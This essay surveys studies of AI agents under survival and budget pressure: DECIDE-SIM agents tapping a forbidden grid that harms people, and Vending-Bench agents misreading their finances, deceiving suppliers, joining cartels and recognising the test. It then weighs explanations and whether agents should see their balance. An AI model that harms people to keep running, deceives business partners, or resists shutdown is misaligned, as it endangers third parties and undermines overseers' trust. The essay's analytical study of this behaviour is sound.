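In another test, a single agent was told to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. On a safe route, seven of the eight models complied every time, and GPT-4o-mini complied 50% of the time. When the only route crossed poison, and the prompt included a warning that stepping on it meant dying soon, compliance fell to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

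An agent that refuses to enter the poison isn't necessarily putting survival ahead of the task, because if it expects to die on the way, it has no reason to think it will collect the treasure. Even the three models that always complied advanced only about seven squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, perhaps because the poison killed them.

### A forbidden power supply

In DECIDE-SIM, the simulation in *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), agents could keep themselves running by harming people. The simulation had four copies of one model and lasted 13 turns. Each agent used one unit of power a turn and needed 12.5 units to last until the end. It could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid. According to the prompt, the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and tapping it directly harmed people.

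Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models, with ten runs in each of three settings. In the scarce setting, each agent started with 10 units and the battery also held 10, so all four could survive by taking 2.5 each. In the other two settings, agents started with 15 or 30 units and needed no more. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Model | Forbidden taps per run, starting with 30 units | Starting with 15 | Starting with 10 | Agents surviving when they started with 10 |
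|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |

Scarcity made some models behave worse. But even when the three worst-behaved models had more than twice the power they needed, they tapped the grid 63% to 78% as often as they did under scarcity. In the scarce setting, one tap per agent would have kept all four running. Gemini 2.0 Flash's agents made 36 taps, so fear of running out can't explain most of them.

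The prompt probably explains some of them. It told each agent that its "primary goal" was to survive by maintaining its power, and that acting decisively was better than waiting for a perfect agreement. One Gemini agent repeated the goal almost word for word before heading for the grid. On the next turn it wrote, "My power is at 16, which is dangerously low", although it needed power for at most nine more turns.

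Changing the prompt also changed the agents' behaviour but did not make them any safer. When Mohammadi and Yavari added text describing guilt after a forbidden tap and satisfaction after sharing power, Gemini 2.0 Flash's taps in the scarce setting fell from 36.0 to 8.5, while Qwen 2.5 72B's fell only from 31.3 to 20.8. When Qwen instead received a message about guilt after each tap, its taps fell to 6.9.

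### An agent that reported its fees to the FBI

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which an agent has the ordinary job of running a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs.

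Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. But in its shortest run, it tried to restock the machine before its order had arrived, and it misread the rule for ending a run, treating ten days without sales as failure. It announced that the business had closed, and when the $2 daily fee kept coming out of its account, it wrote to the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

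Other models misread their situation in similar ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly accused a supplier of not delivering and threatened legal action, eventually giving it one second to pay $30,926.50. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its starting money. Both agents could check their balances, so access to that information doesn't ensure that an agent will use it sensibly.

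Backlund and Petersson also tried removing the daily fee, using GPT-4o mini. Sales didn't rise, and the agent tended to wait for the next day instead of working. This suggests that the fee wasn't limiting sales, but the comparison covered only five runs of one small model and measured sales, not misconduct.

### Making money after the danger has passed

Andon Labs has since replaced the original test with Vending-Bench 2. An agent runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. The new version adds dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page with an average of about $15,515.

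Newer models are much better at the job, but several of them cheat. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six runs of each model, plus four games in which the three competed. None of them colluded, but all three deceived suppliers:

| Model | Average final balance | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments |
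| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories and misrepresented agreed terms |

These agents were making plenty of money. If the fee is still $2 a day, even Opus 5.5's balance would cover it for more than 12 years. An agent might cheat in the first weeks because it fears bankruptcy, but that can't easily explain cheating once it has thousands of dollars, whereas the instruction to make as much money as possible applies all year.

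The threat of bankruptcy also doesn't seem to be the only cause, since Anthropic's earlier models behaved very differently from one another in the same test. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although Opus 4.8 still joined price-fixing cartels and earned less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that deception returned in the next model, which suggests that training had rewarded bad behaviour and that the model found ways to justify it. Opus 5 then invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

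A newer result makes the test harder to interpret, because an agent that suspects it is being tested may not behave as it would if the business, or the threat to it, were real. In November 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had recognised the simulation and recalled details from the paper about it. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model treated a supplier's collapse as a set-up and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and it ranked 12th.

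Other researchers have built similar tests around online shops and supermarkets. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that these tests mainly score the money an agent makes, and that final results alone reveal little about why it succeeded or failed. Such tests therefore can't show whether an agent cheated to stay in business or to raise its score.

### Four explanations

A model may have learned a general tendency to keep itself running. The attacks on the grid are some evidence for this, because nobody had told those agents to survive. But five of the eight models on the grid never attacked, and three walked into poison every time the task required it. Any such tendency varies greatly between models.

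Alternatively, a model may be imitating stories. Human writing is full of characters who fight to stay alive, and a prompt about dying and killing makes a similar story a likely continuation. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to survival reasoning in the text that models learn from. One Vending-Bench run fits this explanation especially well. After deciding that its business had failed, Gemini 2.0 Flash began writing a third-person story about its own despair. While telling the story, it noticed that its stock had arrived, and it went back to selling.

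Obedience is a simpler explanation when the prompt makes survival the goal, as in DECIDE-SIM. One prompt in *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a study of models' risky behaviour under survival pressure, offers the model a choice between following "laws and ethics" and preserving itself, then asks for the "true inner thoughts" that nobody else will know. A model that answers with a secret plan to survive may also be giving only what the prompt asks for.

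Finally, an agent may act to keep itself running because it can't finish its task otherwise. A bankrupt vending business can't make a profit, so even an agent with no concern for itself has a reason to avoid bankruptcy. In Project Vend, an AI agent ran a real shop. Its system prompt, as published by Anthropic, included an instruction to generate profits and a warning that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Researchers have also reported models interfering with their own shutdown. A January 2026 paper, cited in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), connects this behavior with unfinished tasks.

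Researchers could tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts about misconduct caused by the prospect of stopping.

| Change to the experiment | Learned tendency | Imitating stories | Obeying the prompt | Pursuing the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "die" with "the process ends" | Continues | Fades | Continues | Continues |
| Remove the instruction to survive | Continues | Continues | Fades | Continues |
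| Arrange for another agent to finish the task | Continues | Continues | Continues | Fades |

Real results would be less clear, since more than one explanation could be true of the same model. A learned tendency might also have come from reading stories. In that case, the first change would show whether the tendency had become general enough to appear without the language of survival.

Hiding the balance from the agent would test whether its misconduct comes from knowing that it is about to run out of money. Misconduct caused by that knowledge should fade under all four explanations, so the test would not distinguish between them. Any misconduct that continues probably has another cause, such as pressure to make money. Researchers could test the effect of that pressure directly by keeping the instruction to maximise profit, removing the fee and the bankruptcy rule, and counting the lies told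 to suppliers.

Such comparisons would need far more runs than these studies used. If an agent does something seriously wrong in 2% of runs, there is an 82% chance of not seeing it in ten runs. It takes 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

*The Energy Society* (2026) uses a setting closer to a real budget, because agents use up their allowance by generating text and stop when it is gone. An agent that thinks at length about how to survive therefore stops sooner. The paper uses "survival" only as an analogy, which is sensible, and the same care would be worth taking in the prompts.

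### Should an agent see its balance?

An agent that can see its balance can shut down in an orderly way, as Foster proposed. Hiding the balance removes one cue for desperate behaviour, but the agent then can't plan for running out and may guess wrongly about it. The Vending-Bench agents did most of their damage after guessing wrongly about their situation.

Which matters more depends on what the agent could do. Suppose that showing the balance reduces the share of stops that leave a half-finished order from 10% to 2%, and that each such order costs $50 to sort out. This saves an average of $4 per stop. If showing the balance also raises the chance of serious misconduct by one in a thousand, it is worthwhile only if that misconduct would cost less than $4,000. (These numbers are invented, and nobody yet has good estimates of the real ones.)

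The shop's agent should probably see its balance if it can only place small orders with approved suppliers. If it can move customers' money, the host could instead hide the balance and use its own cleanup reserve to deal with unfinished work, so that an orderly stop doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

Hiding a balance completely may be difficult, because an agent can infer a lot from bills and refused requests. It is easier to hide if the owner separates the money for the agent's task from the money that keeps the agent running. The shop's agent needs to know how much it can spend on paper bags, but not how much is left for its server and model. With the money separated, cheating a supplier also wouldn't keep the agent running longer. Automaton, by contrast, tells an agent that it is close to running out of money and sends it to look for income.

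If the agent can see its budget, the host should express it as the time or work remaining. "You have enough for 20 more days" is harder to misread than a bare balance, and near the end the agent may need only "finish this order and start no others." If the agent's notes will be saved and someone else will take over, the host can say so. The handover makes the stop less harmful to the task, so an agent whose only goal is to finish the work has less reason to resist.
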